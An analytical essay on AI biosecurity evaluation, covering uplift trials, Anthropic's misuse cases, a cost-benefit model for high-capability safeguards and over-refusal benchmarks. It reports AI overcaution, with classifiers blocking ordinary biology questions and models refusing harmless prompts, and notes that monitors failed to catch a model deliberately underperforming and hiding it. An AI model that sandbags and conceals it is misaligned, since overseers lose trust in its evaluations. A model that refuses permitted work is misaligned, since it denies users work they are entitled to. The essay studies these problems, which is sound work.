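The models were out of date by the time the results appeared. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, and the paper came out six months later. Righetti, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), notes that companies released four leading models during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Righetti wants such trials every six months to check whether the cheaper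 tests that companies run on each release can be trusted.

Despite its limits, the trial produced results that surprised most of those who had tried to predict them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong records in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

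Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and re-estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, so even forecasters who had expected a much larger effect still thought most of the risk remained.

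### Novices working on computers

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from AI for work done on a computer. Its 57 novices worked on problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, did longer tasks, usually one each.

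The researchers' headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, though this figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. The table gives average percentage scores on four of the tests.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
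| Human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Biology programming task | 16.7 | 77.8 | not tested |
| Long virology design task | 58.2 | 53.4 | not tested |

AI gave no advantage on the long virology task. The researchers had given every participant the published paper describing the method, so people without AI did not have to search for it. This suggests that AI helped elsewhere partly by letting people find information faster.

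Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The evidence for this is thin, because participants were answering test questions rather than asking for help with a weapon, and only 11% used Opus 4, the one model in the study that Anthropic had released with ASL-3 safeguards.

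Amazon tested something closer to an attack, although participants only wrote plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with little relevant training plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. About 140 worked on biology. One group had only the internet, and another also had an unreleased model. A third group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

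The model gave no material uplift in biology, where the researchers found less sign of concern than in the other three fields. Only the radiological plans improved enough to count as material uplift. Experts judged the model's biology instruction equal to a specialist teacher's in 19% of cases, but the biology plans remained poor. The more sceptical of the two expert panels gave the AI-assisted biology plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties.

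Amazon counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans, so a smaller benefit could have gone uncounted. The chances of success are only expert opinions, since nobody carried out the plans.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

A test question contains details that a beginner in a laboratory might not think to mention. Experts wrote the virology questions in technical language and included what a specialist would need for a diagnosis. A novice whose cell culture is dying has to notice the problem, work out which details matter and describe them to the model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored 25.3% on molecular biology questions, about half the 49.2% that the best model scored alone.

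Novices also find it hard to recognise a wrong answer. When participants in that study said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. A mistake that would lose one mark on a computer test can ruin a week's work in a laboratory and everything that depends on it.

Small gains can also be hard to detect in long procedures. In an invented example, if a project has ten steps and a beginner has an 80% chance of getting through each, about 11% of beginners would finish. If AI raised the chance to 90% on five of the steps, about 19% would finish. In a trial as large as Active Site's, that would mean roughly eight successes without AI and 15 with it, too small a difference to be statistically significant. AI can therefore help at many steps without clearly changing the final result, which is much the pattern Hong and colleagues found.

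Some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Models can examine photographs of an experiment, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. When OpenAI introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, it said that tests based on images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work (OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*).

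The participants who used the models most were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so the results may not be due to participants using the models badly. Trials may still underestimate AI, as METR's article suggests, because people take time to learn how to use it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

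Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that wrong advice from the models explained some of the failures. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable way to join them. This part needed no manual skill.

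By the new count, only 29 people in the AI group used both the right pieces of DNA and the right method in their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). The lower rate had made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

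The 29 may have been more capable than the others, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, language models have been improving at work like choosing DNA sequences. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

### Five cases among Anthropic's users

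Trials measure what volunteers can do, but they don't identify who is trying to use AI for dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support a weapons programme. All of them used it from places where Anthropic does not offer its services. Anthropic did not name the people, institutions or countries.

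| Research | What Claude did | What concerned Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread | Its classifiers blocked help with a grant application, but Claude later edited research papers | The work could make the virus more dangerous, and a military institute was to do it |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text | The work could produce a virus able to cause a pandemic |
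| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | The same knowledge could help someone weaken or strengthen a virus |
| Animal venoms as a source of painkillers and other drugs | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and a program to design new ones | The program could also design paralysing agents |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and progress reports | The user asked Claude to keep the descriptions vague |

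Anthropic saw the conversations but had to infer what was happening in the laboratories. It inferred from the later chikungunya papers that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. In the bird flu case, labels in the data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus, although the plan was at a very early stage. The researcher had used two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the models' help was mainly clerical. There was no control group, so nobody can say how much slower or worse any of the five projects would have been without Claude.

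The researchers' intentions are also unknown. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and says "We do not assert that they intended harm". Research on how a virus changes can help people prepare vaccines or spot a dangerous strain early. Hiding an account's location is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because anyone in a country without access to Claude has a reason to do it. The request for vague progress reports is harder to explain, but could reflect ordinary secrecy about state-funded work. Even the scientists might not know how others would use their results. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, in which most researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

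Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presents as fact what Anthropic had only called possible, though it also quotes the company's head of threat intelligence calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation". Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

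The people in these cases were trained scientists, some apparently with access to high-containment laboratories, so the cases do little to confirm the concern behind the 2025 decisions, which was mainly about novices making known weapons. The cases are more relevant to CB-2, the higher threshold, which Anthropic has found harder to rule out for its newer models.

The cases also show the limits of the safeguards. The classifiers blocked the chikungunya application and kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models. But they mostly let the toxin projects through, as Anthropic had intended, because those projects involved new compounds rather than known weapons.

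### How much does AI add?

Sceptics argue that AI adds little because an amateur's main obstacles are materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, not information. The outcome of the laboratory trial supports them, because models that outscored virologists on troubleshooting questions did not noticeably increase the number of beginners who finished the work.

The results give less support to their explanation. More than half of the people with only the internet grew human cells through three rounds without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. More people failed at assembling DNA and producing the virus, but in the DNA task many of those with AI made mistakes before practical skill mattered.

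Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that sceptics treat very different skills as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques such as pipetting in weeks without supervision, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They also note that 7,500 students a year, including some at high school, compete in iGEM, an engineering biology contest. Those students usually have teachers and a laboratory, so their participation is weak evidence of what someone could do alone, but the trial's cell-growing results also suggest that beginners can learn basic techniques.

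However, this argument doesn't show that AI is dangerous. If beginners can learn the basic skills from videos, a chatbot adds little there. To add more, it would have to help with harder skills, such as working out why an experiment failed, and the trial found no clear sign that the models of 2025 could give beginners enough of that help.

Unlike the sceptics, Zhang and colleagues argue that language models may already be substantially lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge, and that people with little experience can now do work that once took years of training. Their results justify this for answering questions and writing programs. However, the only large laboratory trial discussed here found at most a modest effect, and Amazon's participants did not write materially better biological plans with AI. The claim that assistance was already substantial therefore went beyond the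 evidence, at least for novices using the models of 2025.

The high-capability classification may fit newer models better. They make fewer of the mistakes that misled the trial's participants, and they can now have machines do some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. After the researchers showed it the error messages from its first attempts, the instructions worked in all three real experiments. This result weakens the argument that a person's lack of manual skill will always limit what a model can contribute, though three runs of one routine procedure are a small sample and few amateurs have such a robot.

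After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that only 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. They had overestimated AI the first time and may now be overcorrecting.

These trials cannot settle whether obtaining materials is a serious obstacle, because Active Site supplied everything and Amazon's participants never had to obtain anything. A shortage of materials would stop many isolated amateurs, but not a student or technician who already works in a laboratory. Such a person could also ask a model better questions and notice more of its mistakes. Righetti expects trials of trained people to be harder to run than the trial with novices. Experts are difficult to recruit, research on something new has no agreed measure of success, and the work needs closer supervision.

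## When a general model should be treated as high capability

The trials have not settled whether any general model has reached its developer's threshold in biology, and companies usually have a newer model ready before the next trial ends. A developer therefore has to decide whether to apply stronger safeguards based on the probability that its model has reached the threshold. The probability needed to justify the safeguards depends on their drawbacks and how much harm they prevent.

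### An illustrative calculation

Suppose strict safeguards impose a burden of 2 units a month on a developer and its users. If the model is over the threshold and has only ordinary protections, the expected harm is 100 units a month, such as from a 1-in-1,000 monthly chance of a disaster that does 100,000 units of harm. Strict safeguards prevent 80% of that expected harm. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.

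If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, the safeguards prevent expected harm of 80p a month. They are worth having when 80p exceeds 2, or when p is above 2.5%, so they can be justified even if the developer thinks the model probably isn't dangerous.

Suppose the developer thinks a model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold, and then runs a test. The test detects 70% of models over the threshold (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those below it (its specificity). Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be over the threshold, and the test would miss 60 of them. It would clear 720 of the other 800. A model that gets a negative result therefore still has a 60 in 780 chance, or 7.7%, of being over the threshold. That is about three times the 2.5% at which safeguards become worthwhile, so the developer keeps them.

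A negative result from a second, independent test of the same quality would lower the probability to 2.7%, and a third would lower it to 0.9%. But two tests are not independent if the same problem, such as a model's refusals, lowers the scores on both. With the same specificity, a single test would have to detect about 91% of the models over the threshold to justify dropping the safeguards.

The developer could also withhold the model, which would prevent all the harm but lose 20 units of benefits a month. The monthly loss from safeguarded release is 2 units plus the harm that gets through, which is 20p. Withholding is therefore better only if p is above 90%. If p is 20%, the monthly loss is 20 units under either ordinary release or withholding, and 6 under safeguarded release.

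The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Strict safeguards pay above | Withholding beats safeguarded release above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 90% |
| Safeguards cost 10 a month | 12.5% | 50% |
| Safeguards prevent 50% of the harm | 4% | 36% |
| Harm is 10 a month | 25% | never |
| Harm is 1,000 a month | 0.25% | 9% |

The estimate of harm makes the most difference. If it is 10 units a month, even the original 20% probability does not justify strict safeguards. If it is 1,000, the developer should withhold the model at 20%. The negative test lowers the probability to 7.7%, which is below the 9% threshold for withholding, so the developer can then release the model with safeguards.

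### Which inputs are unknown

The burden of the safeguards is the easiest input to measure, because a developer can count blocked requests and the computing its classifiers use. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* provides some evidence about what safeguards stop. It gives results on Marshall and colleagues' question set, which mixes harmless, ambiguous and high-risk requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests and answered 99% of the harmless ones, while the best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk ones.

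A refusal rate doesn't measure the share of harm prevented, though. Safeguards that stop two-thirds of requests might stop nearly all beginners, because a beginner may need dozens of answers, but a persistent user can keep trying.

Nobody knows the sensitivity of the tests, because measuring it would require a set of models known to be over the threshold, and researchers don't have one. The starting probability of 20% is also a judgement.

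The harm is the least certain input. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates it by multiplying the number of attempted attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a success would do. The paper fills in this formula for cybercrime, where one estimate puts the damage at about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but it gives no figure for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts can only guess at all three quantities, and they have no record of attacks to check their guesses against.

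Only the harm that the model adds should count. If attackers could do four-fifths of the damage with other models, the figure of 100 falls to 20, and strict safeguards are worthwhile only above 12.5%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers measure added risk against different baselines, and that capability thresholds often leave out the likelihood of harm and outside conditions such as who might attack. Two developers could therefore agree on a model's ability and get very different answers from the same formula.

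*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes a related objection to precautions for AI systems that might be sentient. A rule that applies above a certain probability gives no guidance to someone who can't tell whether a system is above it. The objection is correct, but it matters less when all reasonable estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. If experts' estimates for a model run from 5% to 60%, the highest is 12 times the lowest, but they all favour safeguarded release with the original inputs. If the estimates run from 1% to 10%, the calculation can't guide a developer because they fall on both sides of the threshold.

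Rough figures can therefore support a decision to use safeguards that impose little burden. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and lean towards safety when data are scarce. Rough figures are a much weaker basis for withholding a model, because a tenfold increase in the estimated harm lowers the probability that justifies withholding from 90% to 9%.

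### Two conditions that are enough alone

A developer can't directly calculate the probability that a model has high capability in biology, but some facts about the model are good evidence that the probability isn't small. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a single evaluation is unlikely to show unequivocally that a model has crossed a threshold, and that it is still unclear which combination of evidence would. Treating a model as high capability as a precaution requires less evidence than concluding that it is, and the cases since 2025 suggest six possible conditions for taking that precaution.

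| Candidate condition | Enough alone? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model matches or exceeds one already classified as high | yes | the earlier classification must still stand |
| Rule-out tests no longer reassure | yes | no other evidence clears the model either |
| The model has gained tools or autonomy since its last full test | no | a previous version close to the threshold |
| Experts report a qualitative change | no | a measured gain, or a previous version close to the threshold |
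| Tests were incomplete or poorly elicited | no | general ability close to that of models classified as high |
| The release is irreversible | no | a real chance that the model is over the threshold |

A general model should be treated as high capability if it performs about as well as a model already classified as high, because otherwise two equally capable models would get different protections. For example, before any adjustment for refusals, GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on three of the four tests for High as the best of the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI already treated as High. Counting refusals as correct raised some of Astra's scores sharply, but OpenAI attributes the increase mostly to safety training, not greater ability.

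OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent", but its biology scores were also close to those of o3, which OpenAI had left below High. Comparing a model with others can't settle its classification when it resembles some that are High and some that are not. The better reason for classifying GPT-5 as High is that OpenAI could not rule out High capability.

Comparing each release with the first model classified as high, rather than with the release before it, prevents small declines from adding up. If a developer compared each release only with its predecessor and counted a score 2 points lower as a match, the tenth successor could score 20 points below the original and still be classified as high. If further study finds that the original is not high capability, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, its successors need another reason for the classification.

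Comparing a model with one already assessed can also show that it needs no safeguards beyond its current ones. Anthropic had already placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, the threshold for help with new weapons, and judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater biological risk than Mythos 5.

A developer should treat a general model as high capability if tests fail to rule this out and no other evidence lowers the probability. When nearly every new model passes a quick test, a pass barely changes the developer's starting probability, which for a leading model is unlikely to be below 2.5%. Claude Opus 4 is a clear example, since none of the planning trial, the agent tasks or the expert reviews gave Anthropic grounds to rule out high capability.

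Claude Sonnet 4 is a borderline case. It scored too high on both virology agent tasks to rule the capability out, but clearing it was reasonable because its gain in the planning trial was small and the reviewers saw little added risk. Passing one quick test can't be enough to make a model high capability. If it were, Meta's Code World Model would qualify because it scored slightly above human experts on virology troubleshooting, even though it was well behind gpt-oss-120b on the same test.

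### Conditions that need support

When a model is given new tools, its earlier clearance becomes unreliable because the developer tested it without them. Chan and colleagues describe a system that combined a language model with planning and specialist software, and helped junior researchers edit genes successfully. They note that such additions can make a system more capable than the model alone.

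ChatGPT agent is a clear case of a general model that should be treated as high capability. SecureBio found that it performed better than o3 on tasks that depended on combining many sources, and roughly the same on other tasks. OpenAI already considered its earlier models to be on the cusp of High, so a modest gain from browsing was enough to justify the classification.

Code World Model with a web browser would be a borderline case. Meta would have to repeat any test that the browser might affect, but the browser alone would not make the model high capability while its scores remained far below those of stronger models. Meta would also have to test any new abilities. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) did not assess autonomous biological research or the use of specialist biological tools, so low scores on its question sets would be weak evidence about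 a model that had gained either ability.

Experts may notice a change before any test measures it. SecureBio's testers thought ChatGPT agent's skill at using sources gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities", and its results on ten hard literature questions were consistent with that view. Expert opinion was less clear on Claude Mythos 5.1. Two chemists rated it close to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third thought it added nothing.

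Experts can also badly misjudge what novices will achieve. Virologists predicted that 40% of the people with AI in Active Site's laboratory trial would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. The developer should therefore respond to a report of a qualitative change by designing a test for it. Until that test is finished, the report justifies treating the model as high capability only if another test has already shown a gain or the previous version was close to the threshold.

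When a model's biology testing is incomplete, its general ability is a fair way to decide whether to treat it as high capability. Incomplete testing alone can't be enough, because every translation program that nobody had tested on biology would then qualify. But ignoring it would let a developer avoid the classification by testing badly. A new flagship model whose testers received the wrong version should get the strict safeguards until they have tested the right one. OpenAI's o4-mini was a borderline case in 2025. Epoch AI thought it broadly as capable as Opus 4, and OpenAI had published much less about its abilities in biology. Under this condition, OpenAI would have had to either treat o4-mini as High or publish better evidence that it wasn't.

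Elicitation may also become harder to trust. OpenAI found that its monitors did not reliably detect when GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to underperform and hide it.

### When the release cannot be undone

Publishing a model's weights does not make the model more capable, so it is not evidence that the model has crossed a threshold. But publication can't be undone, which makes a mistake more harmful. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service. The multiplier is lower if the developer restricts access, and can be above 1 for open weights.

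An irreversible release also removes the chance to act on later evidence. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would produce 20 units of benefit a month for two years. If the model is over the threshold, publishing would also cause 100 units of harm a month, and no safeguards would apply. A developer that had to decide once and for all should publish if the probability that the model is over the threshold is below 20%.

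If a six-month trial could settle the question, the developer should wait for the result whenever the probability is above about 6%. Waiting forgoes at most 120 units of benefits and may avoid two years of harm. This threshold would be higher for a real trial, which would be less conclusive, and lower if the developer offered the model through its own service in the meantime.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the borderline case. After fine-tuning, it performed much like o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had placed on the cusp of High, so a probability below 6% would have been hard to defend. The case for publishing it depended on how little it added to the open models already available. In the same example, if those models would have caused four-fifths of the harm anyway, waiting for the trial would never be worthwhile. A small model weaker than dozens of downloadable ones can clearly be released.

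### Models that should be exempt

The strongest reason not to treat a model as high capability is a test that rules out high capability after a serious effort to elicit it. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 3.7 this way, even though it expected a later model to need ASL-3 safeguards. A model can also be exempt from this treatment without a full set of tests if it is clearly weaker than one its developer has already cleared with the same tools. Programs that can't discuss biology at all, such as speech transcribers, need no biology evaluations.

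A model's small size is not a good enough reason to exempt it from being treated as high capability. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of its three GPT-5.6 models, as High along with the flagship. Restricting who can use a model doesn't justify an exemption either, because the model's capabilities stay the same. A developer might switch off some classifiers for vetted scientists and still protect the weights as it would those of any other high-capability model.

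Unreleased models also need protection, since someone could steal them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, while the company could not yet rule out that its model Astra had Critical capability in computer security, it paused internal work that used the model without meeting stricter security requirements.

An exemption should lapse when the developer adds tools or trains the model further on biology. These conditions concern advice to people, so they do not cover specialised biological models. Their exclusion does not imply that such models are safe.

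### Where the analogy with chemicals and pathogens fails

The rules for chemicals and pathogens deal mainly with accidents. A solvent is toxic regardless of anyone's intentions, but a dangerous model does this kind of harm only if someone tries to misuse it. The risk therefore depends on how many people want to attack, which toxicologists never have to estimate. Protection can also weaken over time because people, unlike viruses, deliberately look for ways around it. They share methods of defeating a classifier or move to another company's model, so the 80% in the calculation can change even if the safeguards stay the same.

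Research that could help people make weapons is a closer precedent in this respect. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argue that scientists' long experience of judging such research can guide tests of AI. They recommend testing models before release, with a focus on abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic.

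AI developers have no dose-response curve like the one that lets a toxicologist divide a dose by ten, knowing that a smaller dose normally does less harm. Anterola and colleagues report a series of Anthropic trials in which participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under Anthropic's limit of 2, but Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the differences may be noise.

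Even a perfect measurement might not produce a smooth curve. Suppose a project has a planning stage that succeeds half the time and a laboratory stage that succeeds one time in 100. A model that makes planning certain to succeed raises the project's overall chance of success only from 0.5% to 1%. If something else makes the laboratory stage easier, the same help with planning raises that chance by far more. Uplift also differs between users, and Chan and colleagues want developers to report it separately for each level of expertise. A margin of 10 points below a threshold therefore can't give the same assurance as a hundredfold margin for a pesticide.

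A company may replace an AI model before a trial of it ends, whereas a toxicity study from 1990 still applies because the molecule hasn't changed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes the risks as "evolving faster than evaluation frameworks can capture". A finding that a model is dangerous usually applies to the next model too, but a developer has to clear each stronger model again.

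AI developers also write their own thresholds, run the tests and interpret the results. A laboratory often classifies its own germs, but it uses definitions written by a government or public health agency. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded that "many models already" give significant help with new weapons if the wording of its upper threshold is taken literally. Anthropic considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the wording. It may have been right, but it could change its own standard after seeing the results, whereas a chemical company can't change EPA's.

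Companies' separate rules can also lead to opposite outcomes. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a computer network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten, but this result had no consequences under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cybersecurity.

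*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that even developers acting in good faith can be biased toward concluding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. They need only one missing or doubtful step to reach that conclusion, whereas concluding that the model has crossed requires evidence about the whole process of making a weapon, which they can't ethically test. The post proposes that developers commit, before seeing any results, to triggers based on things they can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often they have to correct it.

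Outside review is a limited check on developers' decisions. MCNAIR found that Anthropic's decision to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 rested mostly on tests run with people, which outsiders can't easily repeat. In those tests, the model showed poor strategic judgement and gave unreliable advice. NTI's *Risky Business*, from an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's early classification of ChatGPT agent as an example for other companies. However, that decision was voluntary and doesn't oblige other developers to do the same.

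Conditions that others can check would reduce this problem. Anyone can see that a company has given a model a web browser or published its weights, and an outside tester can compare two models on the same questions. The older regimes therefore mainly offer the form of the rule, in which stricter protection applies until good evidence justifies less, but they don't show how large the margin should be.

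### Can precaution forbid every option?

In the best-known objection to precaution, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation even without proof of significant harm, "leads in no direction at all" (*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003). Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps rules out every option. In *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, he adds that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

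This argument applies well to general AI models. Releasing a model might help an attacker, and withholding it might delay a vaccine. Releasing it with strict classifiers might stop a scientist from getting help during an outbreak, or drive users to a model with no classifiers. A developer that refused to accept any risk to health could not choose any of these options.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks, which he attributes to five mistakes. A vivid story about an AI-assisted pandemic could encourage all of them. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, so here they would discount treatments that AI might bring. They assume that nature is benign, so they may worry about engineered diseases and forget the natural ones that a model could help fight. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and on how bad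 an outcome would be instead of how likely it is. They also neglect the indirect effects of regulation.

The objection works against a rule that a developer must withhold a model until proving it safe, but not against the conditions proposed here. These conditions apply to one danger and don't require a developer to avoid every risk. They are based on a calculation that compares the losses from each option, which can show that a precaution isn't justified. If the harm is 10 units a month, a 20% chance that the model is over the threshold doesn't justify strict safeguards, and with the original inputs a 50% chance doesn't justify withholding it.

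This is close to what Sunstein recommends. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, Sunstein (2005) prefers balancing costs against benefits. The 2003 article accepts that regulation doesn't require certainty of harm and that "a risk, even a low one, may well be enough", and it compares reasonable precautions to insurance. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) goes further and argues that cost-benefit analysis can itself support precaution in some cases, depending on how closely AI is connected with other systems and whether failures could cascade. An outbreak that spreads from person to person is a plausible example.

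Sunstein's criticism still applies to how people choose the inputs. A cost of 2 units a month might include computing and staff but leave out research that the classifiers block. If the lost research is worth another 1.5 units, the safeguards are worthwhile only when the probability is above 4.4%, instead of 2.5%. The safeguards also prevent less than 80% of the harm if attackers respond by moving to unprotected models. If they prevent only half, and the lost research is counted, the threshold rises to 7%. The developer in the example would still keep the safeguards after its negative test, because the probability was 7.7%, slightly above that threshold.

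## What the classification costs and what should end it

Of the harms the safeguards cause, blocked research is the hardest to measure, but people who work in biology have described some of it. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to plan a rewrite, in another programming language, of salmon, a genomics program that estimates how active different genes are from RNA sequencing data. A classifier immediately rejected the request and offered to send it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Patro had already converted several of the laboratory's other programs, mostly with Opus models, and the rewrite of salmon eventually happened too, so the refusal only delayed it.

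Silicon Canals reports that journalists found Fable diverted the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. It also reports that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said the word "Hello" alone had triggered the classifier. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

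Anthropic had expected such mistakes when it launched Fable with almost all biology blocked. It said that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules, and far more everyday health and study questions got through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

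A high-capability classification can come with narrower blocks than these. Anthropic (2025) described the ASL-3 measures on Claude Opus 4 as narrowly focused on certain tasks. Fable got wider measures because Anthropic's tests suggested that it could give an attacker help unavailable elsewhere. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that some companies' policies are also slowing public access to AI agents that use specialised biological tools.

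Monitoring is a burden even for people whose questions are answered. Users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same default for the Mythos models. Anthropic plans to offer monitoring that runs on the customer's own systems, but the interim exemption it describes is for cybersecurity customers. A drug company with unpublished results may mind having its data kept more than an occasional refusal.

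### Measuring refusals with BioTIER

Complaints can't show how common unnecessary refusals are. BioTIER, a benchmark by Marshall and colleagues, measures them alongside the necessary ones. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts by hand, in three risk tiers:

- 249 prompts cover a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse these.
- 149 prompts cover research with both beneficial and harmful uses. Models should refuse the general public but may answer verified researchers.
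- 144 prompts are harmless, though many come close to a dangerous subject. Models should always answer.

The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Other language models then judged whether each response contained the substance of what the prompt requested, but not whether it was correct. The table combines some of the results with later ones from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which tracks how models change after release.

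| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | at least 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | at least 98% |

The classification made a large difference to refusal rates at Anthropic but almost none at OpenAI. Claude Opus 4, which had ASL-3 safeguards, refused just over 90% of the hazardous prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time without them, refused 28.1%. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High, refused 73.4%, and o3, which it had left below High, refused 73.1%. OpenAI was already running early versions of the safeguards on o3.

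Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* called over-refusal "a minority failure mode". Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had given safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's, later did far worse than any of those models. In late October it answered the equivalent of about 54 of the 144 harmless prompts. A week later it answered about 82, and its refusals of hazardous prompts had hardly changed. Anthropic had removed many unnecessary refusals with almost no loss of protection, at least on this test.

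These scores overstate how much refusals affect ordinary users. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless prompts are close to a dangerous subject, and the refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were concentrated in those themes. A vaccine researcher is more likely to be refused than a student studying photosynthesis.

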